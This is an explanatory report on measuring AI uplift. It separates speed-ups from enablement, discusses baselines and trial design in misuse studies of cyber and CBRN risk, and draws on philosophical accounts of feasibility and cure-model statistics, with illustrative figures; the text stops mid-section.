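# AI Assistance That Makes Infeasible Tasks Feasible, and How to Detect It

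## What AI uplift is and the two forms it takes

AI uplift is the difference between what a person achieves with an artificial intelligence system and what the same person, or similar people, achieve without it. The term comes up most often in research on misuse, where the worry is that chatbots and other products of large language models make it easier to write malicious software or produce a biological weapon, but it applies equally to ordinary work. Suppose two employees of one company use the same AI system to build a small program that converts old customer records into a new format. The first, a trained programmer, finishes in a day but would have needed a week on her own. The second, a clerk who cannot program, finishes a few days after her. Without the AI system, he would have produced nothing by the end of the month.

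The programmer's gain is a speed-up, which is uplift that makes a task faster or cheaper for someone who could already complete it. The clerk's is enablement, which is uplift that lets someone complete a task that was infeasible for them without AI. Infeasible means roughly that this person, with these resources, had very little chance of succeeding by the deadline. The task need not have been impossible, since the clerk might have written the program himself after a year of evening classes. The two effects also need different measures. Counting finished programs would show no uplift for the programmer, because she would have finished anyway. Hours saved can't be sensibly calculated for the clerk, because he has no earlier time to compare with.

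### What "without AI" means, and who counts as a novice

Every claim about uplift depends on a baseline, which is the tools and help a person would still have without the AI. If the clerk's baseline is a search engine and some programming forums, he is an enabled user, someone who succeeds with AI but would have failed without it. If his baseline also includes a colleague who can program and has time to help, the AI gives him at most a small speed-up.

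Misuse studies often take the open internet as the baseline. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as performing better than with internet resources alone. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies, and found that baselines vary a good deal. Some studies allow the comparison group only basic search or non-AI tools, while others provide human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before AI coding assistants, so a measured gain is always relative to some earlier tool.

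The internet baseline is changing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines and web pages now contain AI-generated text, which reaches people who are supposed to be working without AI. Zhang and colleagues had their no-AI participants search through a Google tab that omits AI summaries. This preserves the comparison with AI users, but makes the baseline slightly different from what an ordinary searcher now sees.

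A novice is a person with little or no training in the task, but studies also define this term differently. Zhang and colleagues define a novice as someone with little to no experience conducting complex biological experiments. Their participants ranged from people with backgrounds in English or philosophy to people with science and engineering backgrounds who could program in Python. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon-led study on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, defines novices by their coursework. Participants in its biology tasks needed at least one college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science, but could not have completed a degree in the field. Participants in its nuclear tasks needed no courses and could have taken at most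 two. A philosophy graduate who never took biology is therefore a novice in the first study but ineligible for the biology tasks in the second.

None of these definitions concerns skill with AI. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used a generative AI tool, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use one.

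### More output per person, or more people

Misuse research cares about the two forms of uplift because they change the total amount of harm by different routes. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, set out those routes in a risk model for cyber attacks. The project, led from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, splits the expected yearly damage from one type of attack into four factors:

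expected yearly damage = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

A speed-up mainly increases the number of attempts per person, because people who could already carry out the attack do so more often. Enablement mainly increases the number of people who can carry it out. Suppose 100 people can mount an attack and each tries twice a year, for a total of 200 attempts. An AI system that doubles their pace raises the total to 400. A system that instead enables another 100 people, who also try twice a year, has the same effect.

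The arithmetic is the same for attempts per actor and the number of actors, but the two have different limits. A criminal who works twice as fast still has to avoid arrest, launder the proceeds and find targets. Attempts per actor did not contribute most to the rise in risk in any of the nine attack scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled. The reasons given include a greater danger of detection by the police, but they came from language models playing the part of cyber security experts, so they are only a hint. The number of actors can grow much more, because people without training far outnumber skilled attackers and trained virologists. Even a very low rate of enablement could therefore add a lot of newcomers. If AI enabled one in a thousand out of a million curious amateurs, that would add a thousand people. Long training plausibly also works as a filter, since it takes patience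 and puts a person among teachers and colleagues who may notice something wrong.

The first factor in the equation counts only the people who would attempt an attack, and most people who gain the ability to do harm have no wish to. Experts also find this kind of factor the hardest to estimate. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cyber security specialists about a ransomware scenario, their answers varied far more on quantities, such as the number of actors, than on probabilities of success. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while a head count has no upper limit. The project advises against using its exact numbers in decisions for now.

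Speed-ups are not necessarily harmless. Murray and colleagues found no single factor that drove the increase in risk across their scenarios. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of capabilities and safeguards, argues that states and similarly equipped groups may gain little relative to their already high capabilities, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms because they have the specialists, proprietary data and laboratories to use it. According to the review, lone actors gain mostly information and help with troubleshooting, and their lack of expertise and practical skill still holds them back.

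### Google DeepMind's two terms

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, has the closest published match to enablement and speed-up. It defines "capability uplift" as an improvement in cyber skills that lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks, and "throughput uplift" as an increase in the scale and speed of attacks. If the clerk and the programmer were attackers, AI would give the clerk capability uplift and the programmer throughput uplift.

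Capability uplift does not match enablement exactly. It includes any improvement in skill, even when a professional becomes slightly better at something she already does well, which adds nobody new to the pool. It also includes a competent criminal becoming able to break into a bank that used to be beyond him. This counts as enablement for that one task, although he is not a novice. Murray and colleagues use a separate term for it, "target uplift", meaning the ability to go after larger and better defended victims.

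Throughput uplift can also be either a speed-up or a new ability. Sending ten tailored fraudulent emails in an hour instead of a day is a speed-up, but one person may never have been able to send a hundred thousand in a week, in which case doing so is a new ability. Rodriguez and colleagues treat both kinds of uplift as consequences of falling costs, because stages of an attack that once took months of expert labour become cheap, and others can afford attacks that only well-funded groups could afford before.

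Attacks by autonomous systems are the third item in the same list, separate from the other two. In these attacks, the AI does the work and the person mainly supplies the goal, an arrangement called delegation. Delegation can have either effect for the person, since a programmer may delegate a task to save time and a clerk may delegate it because he has no other way to get it done.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the AI of the day mainly added speed and scale and did not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. It solved 11, including one of the twelve hardest. Newer models have long since overtaken this one, which dates from early 2025. Even for that time, the exercises leave the question of enablement largely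 open, because they didn't involve any beginners. A breakthrough is something no attacker could do before, but AI also enables a beginner when it helps them carry out a routine attack for the first time.

Gupta and colleagues distinguish generative uplift, where the AI helps a person draw up a plan from scratch, from revisionist uplift, where it helps improve an existing plan. The terms describe when the AI joins the work, and either kind of uplift could be a speed-up or enablement.

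### How a trial measures uplift

Ideally, researchers would watch the clerk build his program once with the AI system and once without, with his memory of the first attempt erased. Since that is impossible, they compare groups. In a randomised controlled trial, they randomly assign participants to work with the AI (the treatment group) or with the baseline tools only (the control group). Everyone does the same task, and the researchers score the results in the same way. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in talent, schooling and motivation, so researchers can attribute a difference in results larger than chance would produce to the AI. Fifteen of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees were randomised controlled trials, ranging from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000.

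Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because the difference between the groups can be zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same complaint and prefers the neutral "treatment effect". It also documents how loosely AI organisations use the word. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has tied it to harmful tasks by bad actors, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which doesn't involve human performance.

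Researchers report a trial's result as either a gain in percentage points or a ratio, and the choice can completely change the impression it gives. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Gain in percentage points | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 | 40 |
| People with some training | 60% | 80% | 1.33 | 20 | 200 |
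| Experts, who now need a day instead of a week | 95% | 95% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Novices gained the most by ratio, while people with some training gained the most in percentage points. Neither column shows the experts' speed-up, because both measure success and not time. Percentage points are better than the ratio for estimating how many more people succeed with AI, because they can be multiplied by the size of the group. A gain of four points among 100,000 novices means 4,000 additional successes, and a gain of 20 points among 1,000 people with some training means 200.

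Ratios are particularly awkward for measuring enablement. In the purest case, nobody succeeds at the task unaided, and the ratio is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. When the unaided success rate is just above zero, the ratio is unstable, and it doubles if the control group has one success instead of two. In the headline result of Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on a set of demanding biology questions and computer tasks (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). A fourfold ratio could mean a rise from 5% to 20% or from 20% to 80%. It also describes accuracy across tasks, not an increase in the number of people who can do biology.

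### Why a benchmark score is not uplift

Developers of AI models publish benchmark scores far more often than trial results. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for the model itself, usually with automatic scoring and no human user. It also has no baseline, so a model earns full marks for a question that anyone could settle with a minute's searching, even though its uplift there is close to zero. Similarly, in the Amazon study, reviewers rated some instructional output as equal to an expert's in all four weapon domains, but Gupta and colleagues could confirm a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological one.

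Benchmark scores also leave out the user. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI models alone often scored higher than novices using the same models, so anyone relying on the benchmark scores would have overestimated what the novices achieved. Benchmarks can instead lead to underestimates, because most biology benchmarks test a single answer to a single prompt, while a determined person can question several models for hours and check one against another. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

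Some researchers use expert judgement to estimate uplift from benchmark results. Murray and colleagues showed specialists hacking tasks of increasing difficulty from two benchmarks and asked how much attackers would gain from an AI able to solve each one. Most estimates rose with the difficulty of the task. But for one factor, a specialist gave the same answer for every task, and another specialist gave a figure three times lower than the level without AI, apparently having overlooked that level. A trial would replace such guesses with an observed difference between people with and without AI. But a trial is much slower to repeat, because it needs a fresh group of participants for each new model, whereas developers can simply rerun a benchmark.

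## What makes a task infeasible for a particular person

A trial can show that more people finish a task with AI than without it. Whether the task was infeasible for them before depends on what counts as infeasible, and "very little chance of succeeding by the deadline" is too loose to settle a disputed case. A more exact definition is:

A task is infeasible for a person if a serious attempt with given resources would have less than a stated chance of succeeding by a given deadline.

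In symbols, with L for the stated level and a vertical bar for "given that":

P(success by the deadline | the person seriously tries with these resources) < L

Philosophers devised most of the cases that show why the definition needs each of its parts. Some were writing about ability, meaning what a person can do, and others about feasibility, a term political philosophers use when they ask whether a reform such as a basic income could really happen. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith) describes a feasible state of affairs roughly as "one we could actually bring about", and most of the difficulty is in saying what "could" means.

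### Possible, likely, or likely if they tried

A task can be infeasible for a person even if logic and the laws of nature allow it. Brennan and Southwood (2007) argue this in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* with the example of a man who knows nothing about medicine and has to perform a delicate brain operation. No law of nature stops his hands from making the right movements, but the operation is plainly infeasible for him.

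Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, shows that the weak reading rules out very little. Suppose only one picker is available to harvest a whole vineyard before the grapes go bad. She will fail however hard she works. But on this reading, anyone reluctant to put her chance of success at exactly zero must call the harvest feasible, just as they would if a fruit-pickers' union were available. Lawford-Smith therefore prefers to ask how feasible something is, and measures this by the probability of success.

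Judging feasibility by probability alone also gives wrong answers. Brennan and Southwood describe a father so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper instead of going to his daughter's hockey game. Nothing prevents him from going, and he would probably get there if he tried. They conclude that feasibility is a reasonable probability of success if one tries. Lawford-Smith adopts the same condition, mainly because people should not escape an obligation just by being unlikely to meet it.

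Research on uplift has its own reason to distinguish unwillingness from infeasibility. Many chemists could make a poison but never will. If their unwillingness counted as infeasibility, an AI system that persuaded one of them to make a poison would appear to have taught that chemist how to do it.

The best-known objection to the conditional test is that some people can't try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives Keith Lehrer's example of a man with a pathological aversion to red sugar balls, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would succeed in taking one from the bowl if he chose to, so the test counts him as able to take one, but he can't bring himself to choose it. Lawford-Smith allows that a very strong phobia or compulsion can make an action less feasible because the person would fail even if they tried. That doesn't quite answer Lehrer, who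 stipulates that the man would succeed. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, gives a better reply by considering only the intentions a person could reasonably form. Someone with severe arachnophobia can't form the intention to pick up a spider, so they don't have that option. Schwarz leaves open how severe the fear must be. For uplift, it seems sensible to treat an incapacitating phobia as a fixed fact about the person, like a missing limb, and to ignore ordinary reluctance.

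A person who avoids a task because of the effort it takes is reluctant, and the task may still be feasible. Lawford-Smith imagines a man, Brett, who could stage his wife's favourite opera to save their marriage. This would be extremely hard work and take all his time and money, but it is feasible. Betting all one's money on black at a casino is very easy, but the chance of doubling it is slightly less than half. Similarly to the opera, many tasks that people take on once they have AI were already feasible, but people did not think them worth the time.

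Southwood has since changed his mind about the whole approach, and argues in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* that the main existing accounts fail, including those based on the chance of success if we try. On his new view, feasibility claims serve to pick out which actions are worth deliberating about. He also argues that intuitions about the word "feasible" can't settle the matter, because competent speakers use it in too many ways, and that philosophers should look at what people use feasibility claims for. Researchers studying uplift can take this advice about method and still keep the older account, because their purpose is to count the people whom AI makes able to do something. They can ask people to try a task and count how many succeed, but it would be much harder to observe whether an option deserved somebody's deliberation.

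### The safe and its combination

Whether a person would succeed if they tried depends on how the attempt is described. Schwarz gives the example of Maisy, who wants to open a safe but does not know that the combination is 448-961-5237. She can dial that number as easily as any other, so if she tried to dial it, she would succeed and the safe would open. But if she tried to open the safe, she would almost certainly fail, because she would have to guess the combination. If every ten-digit number is equally likely, her first guess has one chance in ten billion of being right.

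Schwarz concludes that "can" has two senses. Maisy can open the safe "effectively", because one of the things she is able to do would open it, but not "transparently", because she doesn't know which one. Infeasibility has to mean that a person can't do the task transparently. Otherwise almost no computer task would be infeasible for anyone who can type, since every program is a sequence of keystrokes. A serious attempt therefore means an attempt to open the safe, starting from what Maisy knows and can find out.

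Maisy has all the skill she needs but lacks information. The same is true of a pianist who is asked to play Eddie's favourite piece and can play the *Moonlight Sonata*, but doesn't know that it is Eddie's favourite. One sentence is enough to enable either of them. A person who has never touched a piano couldn't play the piece even if someone told them every key in order. An AI system that only answers questions can therefore enable people like Maisy at once, but can do much less for someone whose hands need training.

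If the combination is on a public web page that Maisy would find in ten minutes, opening the safe was already feasible for her. But public information isn't always much use. In another of Schwarz's cases, Dotty is in a room with three doors and believes that all of them are locked. One is unlocked, but trying a wrong door sets off an alarm and locks the unlocked one, so she can leave only by luck. A novice who finds one correct set of instructions among several wrong ones, and can make only one attempt, is not much better off. AI could make the task feasible for the novice by picking out the correct instructions, even though it adds nothing to what is already public.

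In the simpler version of the story, Dotty wrongly believes that the only door is locked. Schwarz holds that she can open it, and opening it is also feasible under the definition, since she would succeed if she tried. Many people who say they could never write a program may be in the same position. If an AI system gives one of them the confidence to try, and they would have succeeded without its help, the system has led to an additional program, but writing it was already feasible for that person.

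### The beginner who hits the bullseye

Anthony Kenny argued in 1975 that doing something does not prove that a person is able to do it. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and can't repeat it. Kenny thought ability requires more control than this player has.

Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, defends the opposite view, that anyone who tries and succeeds was able to. He points out that it sounds incoherent to say that a child, Susie, might try to hit the bullseye and succeed, but can't hit it. He also argues from probabilities. Susie hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws, and when asked for the chance that she will be able to hit it at 3 pm, people naturally answer 0.1%. If ability required control, the answer should be zero, because everyone knows she has no control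 over whether she hits it. Mandelkern bases these answers on his own intuitions and informal polling, so they are fairly weak evidence about how people in general use the word.

The two views are closer than they look, because Mandelkern restricts his claim to a particular throw at a particular time. He accepts that one bullseye does not show that Susie can hit bullseyes in general. Defining infeasibility doesn't require settling the rest of the dispute, since both sides can accept that her chance before the throw was 0.1%. A few people will complete tasks that are infeasible for them. With the level at 5%, hitting the bullseye in one throw was infeasible for Susie, and it is still infeasible after she has done it, provided she hasn't improved.

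Philosophers who define ability by a threshold reach the same conclusion. Mandelkern cites Malte Willer's view that a person who is able to do something has "a good chance at succeeding" if they try. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Romy Jaster requires success in "a sufficiently high proportion" of the relevant situations in which the person intends to act. Even Schwarz, who treats ability in the weak sense as mere possibility, has doubts about ignoring the odds. In a later blog post, *Ability, control, and chance* (2021), he accepts that he can beat Magnus Carlsen at chess in this sense, since he only needs to move the pieces in a certain way. But quantum mechanics also gives him a tiny chance of jumping 30 metres into the air, and he admits that "the probabilities seem to matter".

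Failure can mislead in the same way. J. L. Austin's example was a good golfer who misses an easy putt that he was able to hole. A single result is therefore weak evidence in either direction. A novice who completes a difficult task with a chatbot may have been lucky, like Susie, and one who fails without it may have been able to do the task, like the golfer. Researchers can't observe a person's chance of success directly, so they have to estimate it from repeated attempts or from the results of similar people.

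The level applies to the whole attempt, which may include many throws. If each of Susie's throws has the same independent 0.1% chance, a thousand throws give her a 63% chance of at least one bullseye:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

The task is infeasible for her at almost any chosen level if she gets only one throw, but it may not be if she has an afternoon and unlimited throws. Retrying is easy when a program just returns an error message, and harder when each failure uses up scarce materials or alerts the police, so a description of the task has to include how many attempts the person gets.

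A claim that a task is infeasible for someone also has to specify what counts as success before the person starts. Kenny pointed out that he could, on request, pick a card from a pack that was either red or black, but he could not pick a red one on request or a black one on request. He argued that this is a problem for theories that treat ability as a kind of possibility, because in standard modal logic, if "red or black" is possible, then at least one of the two must be possible. A probability threshold avoids this problem. If a task counts as feasible when the chance of success is at least 60%, then "red or black" is feasible, with a chance of 100%, while each colour is infeasible, with a chance of 50%. Similarly, a beginner may be likely to complete at least one of ten programming projects but unlikely to complete any particular one. Anyone who let him attempt all ten, and then reported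 that he was able to do the one that worked, would be confusing the ability to complete at least one project with the ability to complete that particular one.

### Five years of study, or a hired expert

Lawford-Smith can't speak Portuguese, but she can enrol in a class now and learn it, so whether speaking it is feasible for her depends on the deadline. It is infeasible by next week but probably feasible within five years. The same applies to a person who could learn virology at university. With a five-year deadline, a serious attempt would begin with enrolling, so the course is part of the attempt. Counting preparation this way is reasonable because, as Lawford-Smith notes, it would be strange to call voting infeasible for citizens who have not registered when registering takes one online form.

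A lack of resources can also make a task infeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a trained tennis player at the service line with an equally trained player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the specific ability to do so now. This report defines infeasibility in terms of specific ability. A qualified microbiologist without a laboratory can't carry out an experiment that day, and AI will not change that. A novice with a well-stocked laboratory may lack only the knowledge. Two studies of the same AI system could therefore report opposite results if only one supplied equipment.

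Other people are also a resource. For Lawford-Smith, an outcome is feasible if any agent anywhere has an action that could bring it about, and she mentions that people sometimes fly neurosurgeons and forensic scientists across the world. This standard would be far too generous if applied to a single person, so she separates "feasible that" from "feasible for". It may be feasible that Jonathan runs ten kilometres because Stephanie can force him to by threatening to spike his vegan meals with dairy. This doesn't show that the run is feasible for Jonathan through his own actions. A claim about uplift concerns what is feasible for the user, and it counts outside help only if the baseline includes it.

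A rich man who knows no medicine can get a brain operation done by paying a surgeon, but performing it himself is still infeasible. Researchers have to specify whether they mean performing a task or getting it done, particularly when they study delegation, where an AI system takes the surgeon's place.

The expert must also be willing to help. Lawford-Smith ignores the person's own motivation but treats the motivation of others as part of the person's circumstances. Lifting North Korea's restrictions on leaving the country is therefore highly feasible for Kim Jong-un, who need only choose to do it, but taking in North Korean immigrants is not very feasible for Australia, because it depends on Kim's choice. So the same budget can buy less help for a harmful task than for a harmless one. A clerk with a thousand pounds can probably find a programmer to convert his customer records, but if a would-be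 poisoner offers chemists the same amount, most will refuse or call the police. A baseline that includes every expert the person could afford would make harmful tasks look more feasible without AI than they are.

### Infeasible for one person, infeasible for everyone

Feasibility here is judged for one person at a time. A task may be new for the user, as a file converter is for the clerk, but routine for thousands of others. World-first novelty, where nobody could do the task before, alone or in a group, is much rarer. Between the two are tasks that organisations could already do but individuals could not. For example, the union can easily bring in the vineyard harvest, but one picker cannot. A machine that allowed one picker to bring in all the grapes would make the harvest feasible for individual pickers for the first time, although groups could always do it.

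World-first novelty and novelty for a particular person need different evidence. A single example of a person or group doing the task before AI refutes a claim of world-first novelty, but it is very little evidence about whether a given novice could have done it. A single success can also establish a world first, even if it was lucky. Schwarz notes that Usain Bolt ran 100 metres in 9.58 seconds only under very specific conditions and had little control over hitting that exact time, but it is still true that he could do it. When an ordinary user succeeds once, however, we can't tell whether they have become able to do the task or were lucky.

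A task can also be infeasible for each member of a group even though at least one of them will almost certainly succeed. If 10,000 people with Susie's aim each throw one dart, the chance of at least one bullseye is over 99.99%, and the expected number of bullseyes is ten. Showing that a task is infeasible for the typical novice therefore doesn't rule out that some novice will complete it.

### Changing the deadline or the level

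AI counts as enabling the clerk to produce a working program if his chance of success is below the threshold without AI and at or above it with AI.

| Deadline | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Verdict with the level at 5% | Verdict with the level at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1% | 40% | Enablement | Infeasible with or without AI |
| One month | 8% | 85% | Feasible already | Enablement |
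| One year | 70% | 95% | Feasible already | Feasible already |

With the same clerk, program and AI system, someone who wanted to report enablement could choose the one-week deadline and the low level, or keep the deadline and raise the level to deny it. "AI enabled the clerk to write the program" has no definite meaning until the speaker states the deadline and the level.

The verdicts also don't show how much AI changed the clerk's chance of success. With a 5% threshold, a rise from 4% to 6% counts as enablement, but a rise from 8% to 85% does not, even though it makes a probable failure a probable success. This is a good reason to prefer degrees of feasibility, as Lawford-Smith does. Counting newly able people still requires a threshold, but if a study also reports the chances with and without AI, readers can choose a different one.

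The philosophical literature does not provide a specific level; Brennan and Southwood ask only for a "reasonable" probability. The choice depends on the consequences of success and failure. A manager deciding whether to give the clerk the job might want a chance of 80% or 90%, because a failure wastes a month. For a dangerous task, the level should be much lower. Suppose that 10,000 people each attempt something harmful once, and that AI raises each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. At the 5% level, the task remains infeasible for all of them, so the number of newly able people is zero, even though the expected number of successes has risen from ten to 100.

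## How a speed-up can turn into a new ability

An AI system that only makes people faster can raise the number who succeed by a deadline, because some of them would otherwise have run out of time. Anyone who just counts successes on that date can't tell these people apart from people who would never have managed the task at all. A model with two quantities shows why. Suppose a large group of people start the same task on the same day. Some would finish it eventually, and the rest never would. The share who have finished after t weeks is

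share finished = p × (1 − e^(−rt))

Here p is the share who would ever succeed, r is their speed, and e is the constant 2.718. If r is 0.1 a week, someone who can finish but hasn't yet has roughly a one in ten chance of finishing in any given week, and takes ten weeks on average. The share who have finished rises quickly at first and then levels off at p.

AI can raise r, which is a pure speed-up, or p, which adds people who would never have succeeded without it. Either change can count as enablement if it raises a person's chance of succeeding by the deadline to the chosen level.

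The formula is a simple case of the mixture cure model, which dates from the 1940s and which medical statisticians use for diseases that some patients survive for good. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, write the share of patients who have not relapsed by time t as

S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S_u(t)

where 1 − p is the share who are cured and S_u(t) is the share of the uncured who have not relapsed yet. Replacing S_u(t) with e^(−rt) and subtracting the result from 1 gives the formula for finishing a task. The event is now a success instead of a relapse, so the "cured" are the people who would never finish.

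Doctors also need to separate the two quantities, because a treatment can cure more patients or only delay relapse in those it doesn't cure. Cipriani, Fiocco and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiple Imputation Approach to Distinguish Curative From Life‐Prolonging Effects*, model the two effects separately for osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. Enablement corresponds to curing patients and a speed-up to delaying relapse, except that a speed-up makes the event happen sooner rather than later. In their simulations, letting every factor influence both the chance of a cure and the timing of relapse made the estimates less precise. A trial of AI assistance would face the same problem, because AI plausibly affects both p and r.

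### The same result after eight weeks

The table compares two imaginary AI systems. The first doubles people's speed but doesn't help anyone who would otherwise never have succeeded to do so. The second leaves speed unchanged but raises the share of people who would ever succeed from 20% to 29%. The figures here and in later examples are illustrative.

| Time since the start | Without AI (p = 0.20, r = 0.1) | Double speed (p = 0.20, r = 0.2) | More people able (p = 0.29, r = 0.1) |
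|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6.6% | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| 8 weeks | 11.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| 16 weeks | 16.0% | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| 52 weeks | 19.9% | 20.0% | 28.8% |

After eight weeks, both systems have raised the success rate from 11% to 16%. A trial that ended then and reported only the final result would show the same uplift for each. After a year, people without AI have caught up with users of the faster system, but users of the other system still lead by about nine percentage points.

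Checking the results earlier doesn't help much. At week 4, the systems differ by 1.4 percentage points, or about one person in a group of 75. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 6,900 users of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. At one year, about 370 of each would be enough. The dates on which people finish add only a little information. Among those who finish within eight weeks, the median time is 2.5 weeks with the faster system and 3.2 weeks with the other, but only about a dozen people in a group of 75 would have finished by then.

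Statisticians call a participant censored if the study ends before the event happens to them. We know only that this person had not finished by week 8. They may have been a few days away or may never have succeeded, and Mudunkotuwa and colleagues call these two cases "observationally indistinguishable" when the study is too short. They illustrate this with a trial of treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia. In one group of 261 patients, the last relapse, death or failed treatment occurred at 4.6 years, and the share of patients free of all three then stayed at about a third until observation ended at 7.3 years. When they cut the same data off at one year, that share is still falling.

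The tutorial also explains a numerical check on whether a study was long enough. It divides the estimated share of uncured patients who are still free of the event by the share of all patients who are still free of it. A ratio below 0.05 suggests that the study was long enough, and the ratio for the leukaemia trial is 0.006. In the illustrative group without AI, 45% of the people who will eventually succeed are still working at week 8, compared with 89% of everyone, so the ratio is 0.50, ten times the limit. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) distinguishes this check from the separate problem of estimating how long a study needs to be. Here p and r are known, so the required length is easy to calculate. The ratio falls below 0.05 after about 32 weeks without AI and after 16 weeks with the faster system. A study could therefore be long enough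 for the group with the faster system but too short for the group without AI.

The 0.05 limit is a convention, and Mudunkotuwa and colleagues note that nobody has established how far researchers can relax the requirement for long follow-up. Judging by eye whether a curve has levelled off is riskier. Yuen and Musta (2024) warn in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* that a curve can look flat too early and lead researchers to overestimate the share of patients who are cured. In a trial of AI assistance, the same mistake would make too many people appear permanently unable to do the task. Follow-up length also matters when interpreting existing studies, because a curve that was still rising when the study ended can't show whether AI changes the final level. For example, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report an eight-week laboratory trial in *Measuring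 Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which AI users finished one task about six days earlier but were not significantly more likely to complete the full workflow.

### Why people run out of time

Users of the faster system are ahead only until the others finish, but in practice many people stop before finishing and never catch up.

Some deadlines are fixed. Grapes rot at the same time however fast the pickers work, and an application that arrives after the closing date is not considered. The formula depends on speed and time only through their product, rt, so doubling someone's speed has the same effect as doubling their time. In the table, people without AI reach 16% after 16 weeks, and users of the faster system reach it after eight.

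Money often limits how long someone can work on a project, too. If an inventor has savings of £4,000 and a workshop costs £500 a week to rent, she has to stop after eight weeks. An AI system that doubles her speed improves her chance of success as much as another £4,000 would, provided the AI costs nothing. Someone who already has enough money for a year would finish sooner with the same system, but would be hardly any more likely to succeed.

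Patience doesn't run out on a known date, but a small addition to the model can represent it. Suppose someone who is able to finish does so at rate r and gives up at rate q. Their chance of finishing before they give up is

r / (r + q)

A hobbyist who would need 100 weeks on average to finish a task (r = 0.01), but gives up after an average of five (q = 0.2), has a 4.8% chance of finishing. If AI makes him ten times faster, his chance rises to 33%. A task counts as infeasible here if the chance of finishing is below 5%, so AI has made this one feasible for him just by saving him time. Following people for longer would not reveal that AI only sped up the work, because similar people without AI would already have given up. Paying trial participants to keep attending removes much of this effect. Such a trial could correctly show that a system only speeds up its participants, even though the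 same system lets many unpaid people at home finish tasks they would otherwise abandon.

The formula also works for the risk of discovery, with q as the rate at which someone gets caught. Suppose a forger would need 40 weeks on average and has about a 5% risk of discovery each week. He has a one in three chance of finishing first. If AI makes him four times faster, this rises to two in three. But if the AI company monitors conversations and reports suspicious users to the police, using the AI can also raise q. If his weekly risk of discovery also rises fourfold, his chance of finishing first stays at one in three.

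An extreme speed-up can create a new ability without any of these pressures. Someone who would take 2,000 weeks on average, or about 38 years, has a 2.6% chance of finishing within one year. If AI makes them 100 times faster, the chance is 93%. In the model, this person belonged to p even without AI, since they would have succeeded eventually. But it would be odd to say that AI only saved them time. "Would never succeed" often means "would not succeed within a working lifetime", and no trial can distinguish the two. The difference also doesn't matter for estimating how many people can do something dangerous next year.

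### Tasks with several steps

Many difficult tasks consist of a chain of steps, all of which have to succeed. Small improvements can then add up to a large one. If a person has a 50% chance at each of five independent steps, their chance of completing the whole task, known as end-to-end completion, is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5^5 ≈ 3%

If AI raises the chance of success at each of five steps from 50% to 70%, the chance of completing the whole task rises from about 3% to about 17%. A 1.4-fold gain at each step produces a 5.4-fold gain overall. With ten steps, the overall chance rises 29-fold, from 0.1% to 2.8%. If a task counts as feasible when its chance of success is at least 5%, AI makes the five-step task feasible, even though no single step was infeasible without it.

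*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a similar rule for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. If an agent has a constant risk of failure for every minute that the work would take a human, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would then succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord called the evidence only suggestive, and later concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data can't support this conclusion either. If each task has a constant risk but some tasks are riskier than others, the tasks together can produce the same curve as a declining risk.

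Multiplying works only if every step is necessary. Murray and colleagues make this assumption for the stages of a cyber attack, but where attackers can choose between methods at one stage, either method is enough. If two independent methods each succeed half the time, at least one of them works with a probability of

0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

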